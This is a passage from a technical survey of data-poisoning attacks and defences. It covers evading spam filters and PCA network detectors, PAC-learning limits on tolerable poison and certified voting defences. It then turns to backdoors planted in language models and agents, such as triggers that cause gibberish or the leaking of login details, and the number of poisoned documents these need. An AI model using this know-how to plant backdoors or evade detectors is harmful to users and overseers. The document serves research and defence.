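Both results apply to a filter that trains on everything it receives. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures the effect of each new message before accepting it for training. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the errors on 50 others. Averaged over several trials, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected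 none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. The defence failed against focused attacks, because a message aimed at one future email has little effect on how the filter classifies the mail it already has.

A second defence recalculated the two thresholds from the training data each time the filter was retrained. The filter then stopped marking legitimate messages as spam, but it classed almost all real spam as unsure, even when the attacker had sent only 1 per cent of the messages.

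The SpamBayes study includes the third step in Laskov and Kloft's framework, the optimal attack, at least in an idealised form. It lacks the fourth, a limit on what that attack can achieve with a given share. The damage at 1 per cent depends on how many rare words the victim's legitimate mail contains, and the 36 per cent was measured on one collection of emails. The study shows that 1 per cent can be enough, but it doesn't establish a smaller share at which a user would be safe.

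### Slow poisoning of a network detector

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that monitors a whole backbone network, the long-distance lines between an internet provider's hubs. It is meant to detect *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a victim with traffic. Their data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The network recorded the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, which gave 2,016 rows of 54 numbers a week.

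The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Although each row has 54 numbers, normal traffic rises and falls in a few common patterns, and four directions capture most of the variation. The detector splits each new row into a part that these four directions explain and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

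A flood from one hub to another adds traffic in a fixed pattern to every link along the route. The attacker wants this pattern to become one of the four main directions, because the flood would then count as normal variation. In the week before the flood, they send extra traffic, or *chaff*, along the same route. A steady stream would add no variation, so the amount of chaff has to change over time.

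A simple version of the attack adds a fixed amount of chaff at random moments. A better version adds chaff when the route is already busy, and adds more the busier the route is. This raises the variance more because variance depends on squared deviations. If honest traffic is 10 units above its average and the attacker adds 5, the squared deviation rises by 125, from 100 to 225. Adding the same 5 units when traffic is exactly average raises it by only 25.

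On clean data the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. When chaff raised the traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4 per cent, the miss rate doubled, and when it raised the traffic by 10 per cent, the miss rate reached 24 per cent. In the two cases, chaff made up 3.8 and 9.1 per cent of all traffic on those links. The second figure is close to the critical shares for the web exploits, but those are shares of training points, each of which is either honest or the attacker's. Each row of the network detector's data mixes honest traffic with the attacker's, so an attacker who supplies 9 per cent of the traffic on a few links can alter a much larger fraction of the rows.

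This attack also has no single critical share, because the attacker's chance of avoiding detection rises gradually with the amount of chaff. Any threshold depends on which chance counts as success. With a 24 per cent chance, about three out of four floods still cause an alarm, which may deter an attacker who has one opportunity but not one who can try again every week.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes the attack and a defence in more detail. The attacker controls a router, or enough customers, at the hub where the flood will enter the network. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or remove anyone else's, much like the attacker with "append" permission at the web server. Each week, the operator removes anything the detector flagged as abnormal from the previous week's data and retrains the detector on the rest.

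Weekly retraining makes a slow attack possible. A large amount of chaff in a single week might set off alarms, but an attacker can start with a little, wait until the retrained detector classifies it as normal, and send somewhat more the next week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the *Boiling Frog* attack, after the folk tale of the frog that doesn't notice its water getting hotter. According to their 2008 paper, increasing the volume by 5 per cent each week gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. If the increases compound, the volume rises by about 16 per cent over that period. *ANTIDOTE* reports that the slow attack can raise the miss rate as high as the sudden one with far less chaff, though it takes longer.

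An attacker can therefore partly make up for a lower volume of traffic against the network detector by taking longer, whereas extra time against the centroid detector does not make up for a share below the critical one.

Using more than four directions did not protect the detector. The defence in *ANTIDOTE* replaces variance with the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the data from their own median, and looks for directions in which it is large. A few extreme values can dominate a variance but hardly affect a median. The defence also uses a new alarm threshold that allows for more frequent large deviations in normal traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of chaff brought the original detector close to random guessing, while their own kept a much better balance between missed floods and false alarms. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as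 the original.

In these experiments, the new median-based detector resisted attacks designed for the original detector much better than the original did. To derive the smallest effective amount of chaff, somebody would also have to find the best attack against the median-based method.

### Later detectors and smaller shares

Later studies of security detectors also tested backdoors, some of which need far less data than the attacks above. Severi, whose tests on Windows malware used a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, also attacked classifiers that detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The classifiers use summaries of each machine's connections over 30 seconds. The attacker doesn't control the labels and must add the backdoor's pattern to harmless traffic.

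Severi tested how conspicuous this is by measuring how far poisoning 1 per cent of the data changed the distribution of values in the connection records. For comparison, he measured the distance between the clean training data and the clean test data, which was 0.24 on a scale where 0 means identical. An operator who watches for changes in the data to detect poisoning has to allow for differences of that size even when there is no attacker. To make the poisoned records harder to spot, Severi also generated their remaining values from a statistical model of real connections, so that the numbers of packets and bytes would be consistent with each other.

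Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues reported a rate of 0.001 per cent in 2026, a thousandth of Severi's. In FIRST's ten days of traffic, that would be one or two requests. A limit on the attacker's share of traffic could not exclude so few, and the defender would have to check requests one by one. They would hardly affect the centroid detector, because under the average-out rule two requests in a window of 1,000 can move its centre by at most 0.002 radii.

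## What shares defeat other kinds of learner?

The shares in earlier experiments range from 15.2 per cent of requests, for the WebDAV exploit, to 0.001 per cent of the training data, for some backdoors. Each figure comes from one attack on one learner, so it doesn't show whether a better learner could have withstood the same attack. Some theorems can show this because they hold for every learner.

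### A limit for every learner

Computational learning theorists study this question in the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and produces a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The learner must keep this error below a chosen limit ε with high probability, whatever the distribution of honest examples.

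A year later Valiant added an attacker. Each example comes from the attacker with probability β, independently of the others, and the attacker may supply any input with any label. Attack points arrive in the same way in Kloft and Laskov's model, so β corresponds to the traffic ratio ν. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), even with unlimited data and computing time.

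The proof needs only two rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Suppose two rules for a spam filter agree on all mail except newsletters, which one rule treats as spam and the other as legitimate. If newsletters make up a share ε of honest mail, a filter that uses the wrong rule has an error of ε, which is already too high.

Whenever it is the attacker's turn, they send a newsletter with the wrong label. Correctly labelled newsletters then make up (1 − β)ε of all examples, and wrongly labelled ones make up β. The two are equal when

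(1 − β)ε = β, that is, when β = ε/(1 + ε).

Half of the newsletters now carry each label, and the learner would see the same mixture if the other rule were correct, so more data can't show which rule is correct. Whatever the learner concludes about newsletters, it is wrong in one of the two cases. An attacker with a larger share can use the surplus to send honest examples.

For ε = 0.1 the limit is 9.1 per cent. Out of 1,100 examples, the attacker supplies 100, which cancel the 100 newsletters among the 1,000 honest examples. Kearns and Li let the learner request examples of each class separately, which makes their proof slightly longer. The single-stream version follows Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

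The bound is tight if one of the available rules is perfectly correct. In that case, a learner can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The correct rule disagrees only with the attacker's examples, which are a share β of the total, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most a share β. Even if all of those disagreements are with honest examples, the chosen rule is wrong on at most β/(1 − β) of the honest examples. With enough data, its error on new examples is about the same, and β/(1 − β) is below ε exactly when β is below ε/(1 + ε).

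But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take far too long. Kearns and Li show this for conjunctions, rules that require several yes/no features to be present or absent. An efficient learner that produced conjunctions and came close to the limit would also give a better approximation method for set cover, a hard optimisation problem. The learner also needs more data near the limit. If β is Δ below the limit, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound on the number of examples of the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where d measures how rich the family of rules is. Reducing Δ from 1 percentage point to 0.1 multiplies the first term by 100.

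### How this compares with the centroid detector

The limit has the same form as the centroid detector's critical ratio, D\*/(1 + D\*). In attack points per honest point, the threshold is ε for the spam filter and D\* for the centroid detector. In both cases the attacker has to outweigh the honest data that oppose the attack. For the spam filter, those data are only the newsletters, a fraction ε of honest mail, and each newsletter cancels one attack point. For the centroid detector, they are all the honest requests, but each request cancels only D\* of an attack point at the moment the attack succeeds.

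The PAC limit never exceeds one third, because an error limit ε of one half is no better than guessing. This cap does not apply to D\*.

Kloft and Laskov's formula describes how much poisoning one detector can withstand on average. The PAC limit is the share of poisoned data that no learner can withstand for every distribution of honest data, but a particular learner may fail at a much smaller share. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the best learner in the PAC model has an error of about 1 per cent, while SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. This comparison slightly exaggerates the weakness of SpamBayes, because no rule it could have learned was perfectly correct even on clean mail.

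A learner with a low overall error can also still fail on a particular input. If only one honest example in 100,000 contains a certain pattern, an attacker with about 0.001 per cent of the data can supply as many wrongly labelled examples of that pattern as there are honest ones. The smallest backdoor attacks use the same share.

Learners that see only one class of examples, as most anomaly detectors do, have an even lower limit. The reason can be shown with *t* inputs and *t* possible rules, each of which excludes a different input. A share ε of the honest data falls evenly on the t − 1 inputs that the true rule accepts. The attacker needs to send the excluded input only as often as each of the others arrives, which takes slightly less than ε/(t − 1) of the data. The learner then sees all *t* inputs equally often and can't tell which to exclude. For conjunctions of 100 yes/no features and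 ε = 0.1, Kearns and Li's limit is about 0.1 per cent. This is consistent with the 15.2 per cent for the centroid detector, which applies to one exploit at a known distance and to honest requests with a fixed mean.

### Attackers who choose what to replace

Chance decides which examples the attacker controls in Valiant's model. Diochnos calls this noise, and reserves the word poisoning for attackers who have a budget and choose which examples to alter. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, analysed an attacker closer to the second description. This attacker sees the whole training set first, then removes about a share β of it and substitutes examples of their own. No learner can then guarantee an error below 2β. (The ML Anthology, an online index of papers, reproduces the abstract with this inequality reversed.)

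For ε = 0.1, an attacker who can replace training examples needs to control 5 per cent of the data instead of 9.1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training emails are correctly labelled newsletters. The attacker replaces 50 of them with wrongly labelled ones, leaving 50 with the correct label and 50 with the wrong one. Each replacement has twice the effect of adding an example, because it also removes an honest one that opposed the attack. The attacker must be able to edit the stored data, which an insider may be able to do but a visitor to a web server can't.

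Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that this extra power matters little when the learner has limited computing time and must handle every distribution. If an efficient learner achieves an error of ε against Valiant's attacker, another efficient learner achieves about ε(1 − β) + β against the attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt. Inserting the best possible value, ε = β/(1 − β), gives 2β again.

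The result is very different for a learner designed for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of cryptography. For any factor *r*, they then construct a family of rules that an efficient learner can master despite some share β of randomly placed attack examples. If the attacker can choose which examples to replace, a share of β/r prevents every efficient learner from reaching even 51 per cent accuracy. The share a learner can tolerate from an attacker who can only add data may therefore be far too high for one who can also replace it. The gap shrinks to a factor of about two for learners that ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears with both labels.

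All these limits on the error assume that the final rule always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that can't tell which label is right for newsletters could toss a coin for each one. It would be wrong on half of them, so its error would be ε/2 whichever rule was correct. The attacker would then have to dispute twice as much mail to do the same damage. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but their proof of the general limit does not give the same constant for those rules.

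Researchers had known since 1999 that tossing coins could at best halve the error, but they could achieve this only with impractically large amounts of data. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, constructed a learner that does so with a moderate amount, given a routine for finding the rule that best fits the data. The critical share against Valiant's attacker becomes 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is also how *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states the limit. Blanc also found the best possible errors against the attacker who chooses: 1.5β if the learner must handle every distribution and β if it knows the distribution of honest inputs. For an error limit of 10 per cent, these results give the following critical shares:

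| What the attacker can do | Rule with fixed answers | Rule that may toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Supply examples at random moments | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Choose which examples to replace; learner must handle every distribution | 5% | 6.7% |
| Choose which examples to replace; learner knows the distribution of inputs | 5% | 10% |

Randomizing decisions helps a spam filter more than it would help the web server, because an attacker whose exploit gets through half the time can send it again.

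### What a median's 50 per cent means

Statisticians who study contaminated data use a different threshold, the *breakdown point*, which is the smallest share of the data with which an attacker can move an estimate as far as they like. For the mean, a single value is enough. If an attacker raises one of 1,000 values by a million, the mean rises by 1,000. The median has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, because it can't leave the range of the honest values as long as they are in the majority.

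The median can still move a long way within that range. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution and the attacker places a share β of all values far to the right. Half of all values must lie to the left of the median, and all of these are honest, so the median moves to the point below which a fraction

0.5/(1 − β)

of the honest values lie. With 10 per cent of the data the attacker moves it by 0.14 standard deviations, with 30 per cent by 0.57, and with 45 per cent by 1.34.

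The median is more fragile when honest data form two groups. If 55 honest values are 0 and 45 are 10, the median is 0. Adding 11 false values of 10 raises it to 10, so an attacker with about 10 per cent of the data can move the median across the entire range of honest values. The breakdown point is still 50 per cent, since the attacker can't move the median beyond 10 without a majority.

A breakdown point is the share at which the damage becomes unlimited, but an attacker may need much less damage than that. The centroid detector rates as excellent by this standard, because its expected displacement has a finite limit for every share below 100 per cent, yet a little over 15 per cent of the traffic is enough to get the WebDAV exploit accepted.

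### Certificates by majority vote

The PAC limits concern the worst distribution that could occur. An operator with a trained model may prefer a *certificate*, a proof for that model and dataset that no attack within a stated budget can change a stated outcome. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the contents of an example, assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after division by *k*.
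2. A separate model learns from each part.
3. All *k* models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models classify an image, with 160 voting for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. The most harmful change turns a vote for "cat" into one for "dog", which reduces the 100-vote lead by two. Forty-nine poisoned examples therefore can't change the result, but 50 could produce a tie at 110 votes each. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so the certificate covers 50 examples if "cat" is that class and 49 otherwise.

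Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the hash may put the new version in a different part, which would affect two models. The certificate here therefore covers only 24 or 25 altered examples. It holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, even if the attacker knows the hash function and aims each example at a different model.

The operator can compute the certificate from data that may already contain poison. A lead of 100 votes still proves that removing any 49 examples would leave the prediction unchanged. If the attacker added no more than 49 examples, the prediction is therefore the one that clean data would have produced. It may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

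The guarantee covers few examples on difficult tasks. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples, or about 0.8 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine examples, or 0.018 per cent. On a set of German traffic signs it was 20, or about 0.05 per cent. Dividing the data into more parts gives more votes, but each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes.

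If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely train on all the images, as long as it uses only the labels from its own part of the data. With this variant, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), such certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the backdoor's pattern alone can't fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed scheme, which improves the certificates.

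The certificate for the image with 160 votes for "cat" doesn't show that 51 poisoned examples would be enough to change the verdict. Most added examples would not turn a vote from "cat" to "dog", so a real attack may need many more.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that the figure of nine examples out of 50,000 is low mainly because CIFAR-10 is hard to protect, rather than because the method is weak. Suppose that even the best learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a certain input reliably. A training set of *N* examples is then enough to train *N*/*n* separate models, and their vote can withstand a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no other defence does better by more than a constant factor.

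Under the conjecture, the lethal dose is on the order of 1/n of the training set, where n is the number of examples the task requires. This share does not depend on how many examples the operator has collected. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the honest data and can both insert and remove examples.

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three idealised tasks. The proofs exclude learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat", because poisoned data can't affect them.

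- *Naming groups.* The inputs already fall into *k* perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes a number of examples proportional to *k*, since the learner must see the relevant group at least once. An attacker can make two labels indistinguishable by changing a share of the order of 1/k.
- *Memorising.* There are *m* inputs with unrelated labels, so the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to *m*, and the attacker needs a share of the order of 1/m.
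- *Gaussian clouds.* Each of *k* classes forms a round cloud of points around its own centre. The learner needs at least a number of examples proportional to k/Δ, and the attacker needs at most a share of the order of Δ/k. Here Δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the input lies almost equally close to two centres.

The proof for the third task gives only a minimum for the number of examples needed. If the learner actually needs many more, the two results no longer imply that the attacker's share is of the order of 1/n. The conjecture seems to fail when honest labels are noisy. Suppose the learner has to find the more common of two labels for one input, and the honest labels split 51 to 49. Taking the majority vote of about 4,100 labels gives the right answer nine times out of ten, so for a training set of a million, N/n is about 240. But to overturn a majority of 510,000 to 490,000,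 the attacker has to change about 10,000 labels. A constant factor can't account for the ratio between these two numbers, because it becomes ten times larger when the split is 50.1 to 49.9.

Learners that need less data may still be more robust where labels are mostly reliable, as in image classification. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the voting models better *data augmentation*, which means also training them on slightly altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the operator could divide the data into twice as many parts. The number of poisoned examples covered by the certificates roughly doubled, and on the traffic signs it more than tripled.

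### Models with many parameters

Another way to protect a learner is to limit each example's influence during training. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability of a class. Training adjusts the weights, the model's parameters, in small steps. For each example, the program calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a change in each parameter would affect the error on that example. The average of all the gradients determines the next step.

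A single poisoned point can control a learner that averages gradients. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that, for any honest dataset and any target model, an attacker can construct one point that makes training produce the target. This point's gradient is just long enough to cancel all the others at the target. The usual remedy is to replace the average with a more robust alternative, such as the *clipped mean*, which shortens long gradients to a fixed length before averaging, or the *geometric median*, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. An attacker can't move either one arbitrarily far as long as honest points outnumber poisoned ones.

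Hoang shows that an attacker may still be able to choose the model. Against linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest data and labels them with the target model's own predictions. At the target these *P* points have no error, so their gradients are all zero. Each of the *H* honest gradients pulls the geometric median away from zero with a force of 1 in its own direction. With *p* parameters, the honest gradients point in so many different directions that they mostly cancel. On average the pull that remains is at most 12/√p per honest point. The geometric median stays at zero if the *P* poisoned points outweigh the total, and after a small allowance for chance the condition becomes

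P ≥ 13H/√p, or p ≥ 169 (H/P)².

At one million parameters, the attacker needs 1.3 poisoned points for every 100 honest ones. The threshold is a ratio of poisoned to honest points, as it is for the centroid detector and the PAC limit. But here it falls as the model grows, because each honest point contributes less to the direction in which training should move.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

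- Honest feature vectors are independent and *isotropic*, which means that no direction is more common than another.
- The attacker can choose features as well as labels. Hoang estimates that attacks which only change labels are weaker by a factor of √p.
- Training uses the geometric median or the clipped mean, without any penalty for large parameters.
- The model has at least 1,024 parameters, and the number of honest points is at least 6,272 p ln p.

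For a million parameters, the last condition requires about 87 billion honest points, and the attack then uses more than a billion poisoned ones. Hoang also gives a version for smaller datasets, where 728 √(H ln p) poisoned points are enough. With a billion honest points (H) and a million parameters (p), that is about 86 million, or 8.6 for every 100 honest points. At the minimum of 1,024 parameters, the attack in the main theorem uses 41 for every 100. These figures are upper bounds on what the attacker needs, so a better proof might reduce them.

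Real data rarely vary equally in all directions. Kloft and Laskov's recorded requests, for example, varied mainly in about 250 directions in a space with millions of dimensions. Honest gradients from such data would cancel less completely, and the attacker would probably need more points.

The theorem also shows only that the target is a *stationary point*, meaning that training would stop if it reached that model. It doesn't show that training from an ordinary starting point would get there. It doesn't cover neural networks either, although Hoang argues informally that something similar may happen to them at larger sizes.

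Hoang's experiments tested two other robust averages. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each gradient coordinate separately, and the *trimmed mean* discards the most extreme values of each coordinate before averaging. Each dataset contained 5,000 honest points with artificial features, with the most important first. Hoang varied how many features the model could use and averaged the results over ten runs.

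Without an attacker, linear regression with the trimmed mean kept improving as it gained features, up to all 5,000. Under attack, the error first fell as the model gained features and then rose, eventually above that of a model that had learned nothing. Two poisoned points among 5,002 did serious damage. The coordinate-wise median was more resistant, but poisoning less than 1 per cent of the data still harmed it badly. The best number of features fell as the number of poisoned points rose, so an operator who expects an attack may do better with fewer features.

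Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with at most 1 per cent of the data poisoned. In all these experiments the attacker inserted false gradients directly instead of constructing poisoned examples. For linear and logistic regression with unrestricted features, the two methods are equivalent, because for any gradient there is an example that produces it. But pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker who can only submit images may not be able to produce the damaging gradients used on MNIST.

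## Does the share or the number of poisoned documents matter for language models?

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may add to it. In the first and longest stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers then *fine-tune* the model on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can try at either stage to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a rare phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

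Until 2025, researchers usually described the size of attacks on pretraining as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with various goals by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text. The backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish survived later training even when they poisoned only 0.001 per cent. But they trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth also cut the number of poisoned documents to a tenth. Their results therefore can't show whether the share or the number matters.

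### The near-constant number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute separated the effect of the share of poisoned documents from that of their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. The training sets therefore grew from 12 to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

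The backdoor again made the models produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The models continued 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and an attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

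No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of all four sizes learned it from 250. In Anthropic's published plots, the smallest model ended at an increase of about 240 with 250 documents, and the larger ones at roughly 400 to 500. The effect varied between models but did not weaken as the training set grew. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460.

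The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. A model with P parameters trains on 20P tokens, so the poisoned share is

420,000 / (20P) = 21,000 / P.

This share is inversely proportional to the model's size. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to make up 0.1 per cent of the text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents for a share of 0.1% |
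|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

An estimate based on a share of 0.1 per cent would thus overstate the number of documents needed for the largest model by a factor of about 600. No other fixed share would give much better estimates. At 0.001 per cent, the smallest model's training data would contain about 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed, while the largest model's would contain about 1,550.

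Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a real dilution by the additional honest text in the comparison across sizes. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects because they change the amount of text for a model of fixed size. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is direct evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, but only over a fourfold range of training text.

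Souly and colleagues also tested a larger model, the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, starting from versions saved about a quarter of the way through its original pretraining, halfway through and near the end. They trained each version further on *batches*, the groups of examples that a model processes between two updates of its parameters, in which every example was poisoned. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Four batches were enough to install it in all three versions, however much clean text the model had already seen.

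Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The attacks had different goals, but how the examples are distributed across batches probably matters too. In another test, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so concentrating the examples in a few updates wastes some of them. The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the honest data grow, but it can vary with other features of the attack.

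### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger followed them. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned ones. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switches the language worked on more than 80 per cent of triggered prompts once the training set contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of 1,000 examples, but 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of 100,000.

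Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results and found that, in fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grows approximately with log log n, where n is the size of the training set. If the number is proportional to log log n, it rises by about 26 per cent when the training set grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger sets. Training settings had a bigger effect. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of 16, the required number rose from 20 to 90.

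In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with an *agent*, a language model that acts by running commands or using other software. Their backdoor makes the agent leak the user's login details once the date reaches a chosen year. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of ordinary ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even when these made up almost half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. These results confirm that a large share can't make up for too small a number. They are weaker evidence about dilution, because the number of ordinary examples varied only fourfold.

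*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies this result with a broader test of dilution, using fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes a model answer "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, however, adding clean ones weakened the backdoor. The decline came as the average batch of 128 examples began to contain less than one poisoned example, which happens here when the training set exceeds 64,000 examples. This can't be a general threshold, because 1,500 poisoned examples still worked at about half a poisoned example per batch. Dilution can apparently still defeat an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples, but not one with three times as many, at least within this range.

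### Other goals need other numbers

The figure of 250 also does not apply to other behaviours. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports attacks on fine-tuning that bias a model's answers on one chosen task. Ten poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 26 per cent across 12 models when each example mentioned the attacker's target once, and 57.7 per cent when each mentioned it five times. A count of documents therefore leaves out part of the attacker's effort, as a count of messages did in the attack on SpamBayes. Anthropic similarly points out that, in pretraining, an attacker who can get one web page into the data can make that page longer.

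Harder goals may take far more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once.

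When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time if the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and 10.5 per cent of the time if it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1 and 2.1 per cent. Larger models were thus more vulnerable to the same amount of poison, which supports the suspicion that model size offsets some of the dilution in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

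Hu and colleagues also reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents. The rare string then worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run. These documents contain about 500,000 tokens, somewhat more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in all of Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured success after further clean training, but it suggests that the required number depends strongly on the attacker's goal. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this number would also stay constant as the corpus grows.

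### Why more honest text hardly helps

Honest documents hardly ever contain a rare trigger, so even ten times as many of them do little to counteract what a model learns about it from the poisoned documents. The centroid detector differs because honest requests pull its centre back. This explanation is an inference from the experiments. Souly and colleagues instead point to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples.

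Suppose the attacker adds K documents containing the trigger to M honest ones, and a fraction q of the honest documents contain it as well. The attacker's share of the documents that matter is then

K / (K + qM).

If q is zero, this share is 100 per cent however large M is. The attacker then needs only enough documents for the model to learn the association at all, which would explain why 100 were too few. But suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one honest document in 100,000. Among 10 million honest documents, 100 contain the phrase, so 250 poisoned documents make up 71 per cent of all the documents containing it. Among a billion honest documents, 10,000 contain it, and the poisoned share falls to 2.4 per cent. The attacker would need 25,000 poisoned documents to bring it back to 71 per cent. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should grow with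 the amount of honest data when the trigger is common. Souly and colleagues used rare triggers, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

Some details of the experiments fit this explanation. In the Llama tests, every poisoned example came with one harmful question that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Most of the 100,000 examples were harmless instructions, which diluted the poison but had little to do with harmful questions or the trigger. In a later test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that already had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, although thousands of neutral examples had not prevented it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these examples came after the poison, while the neutral ones were mixed in with it.

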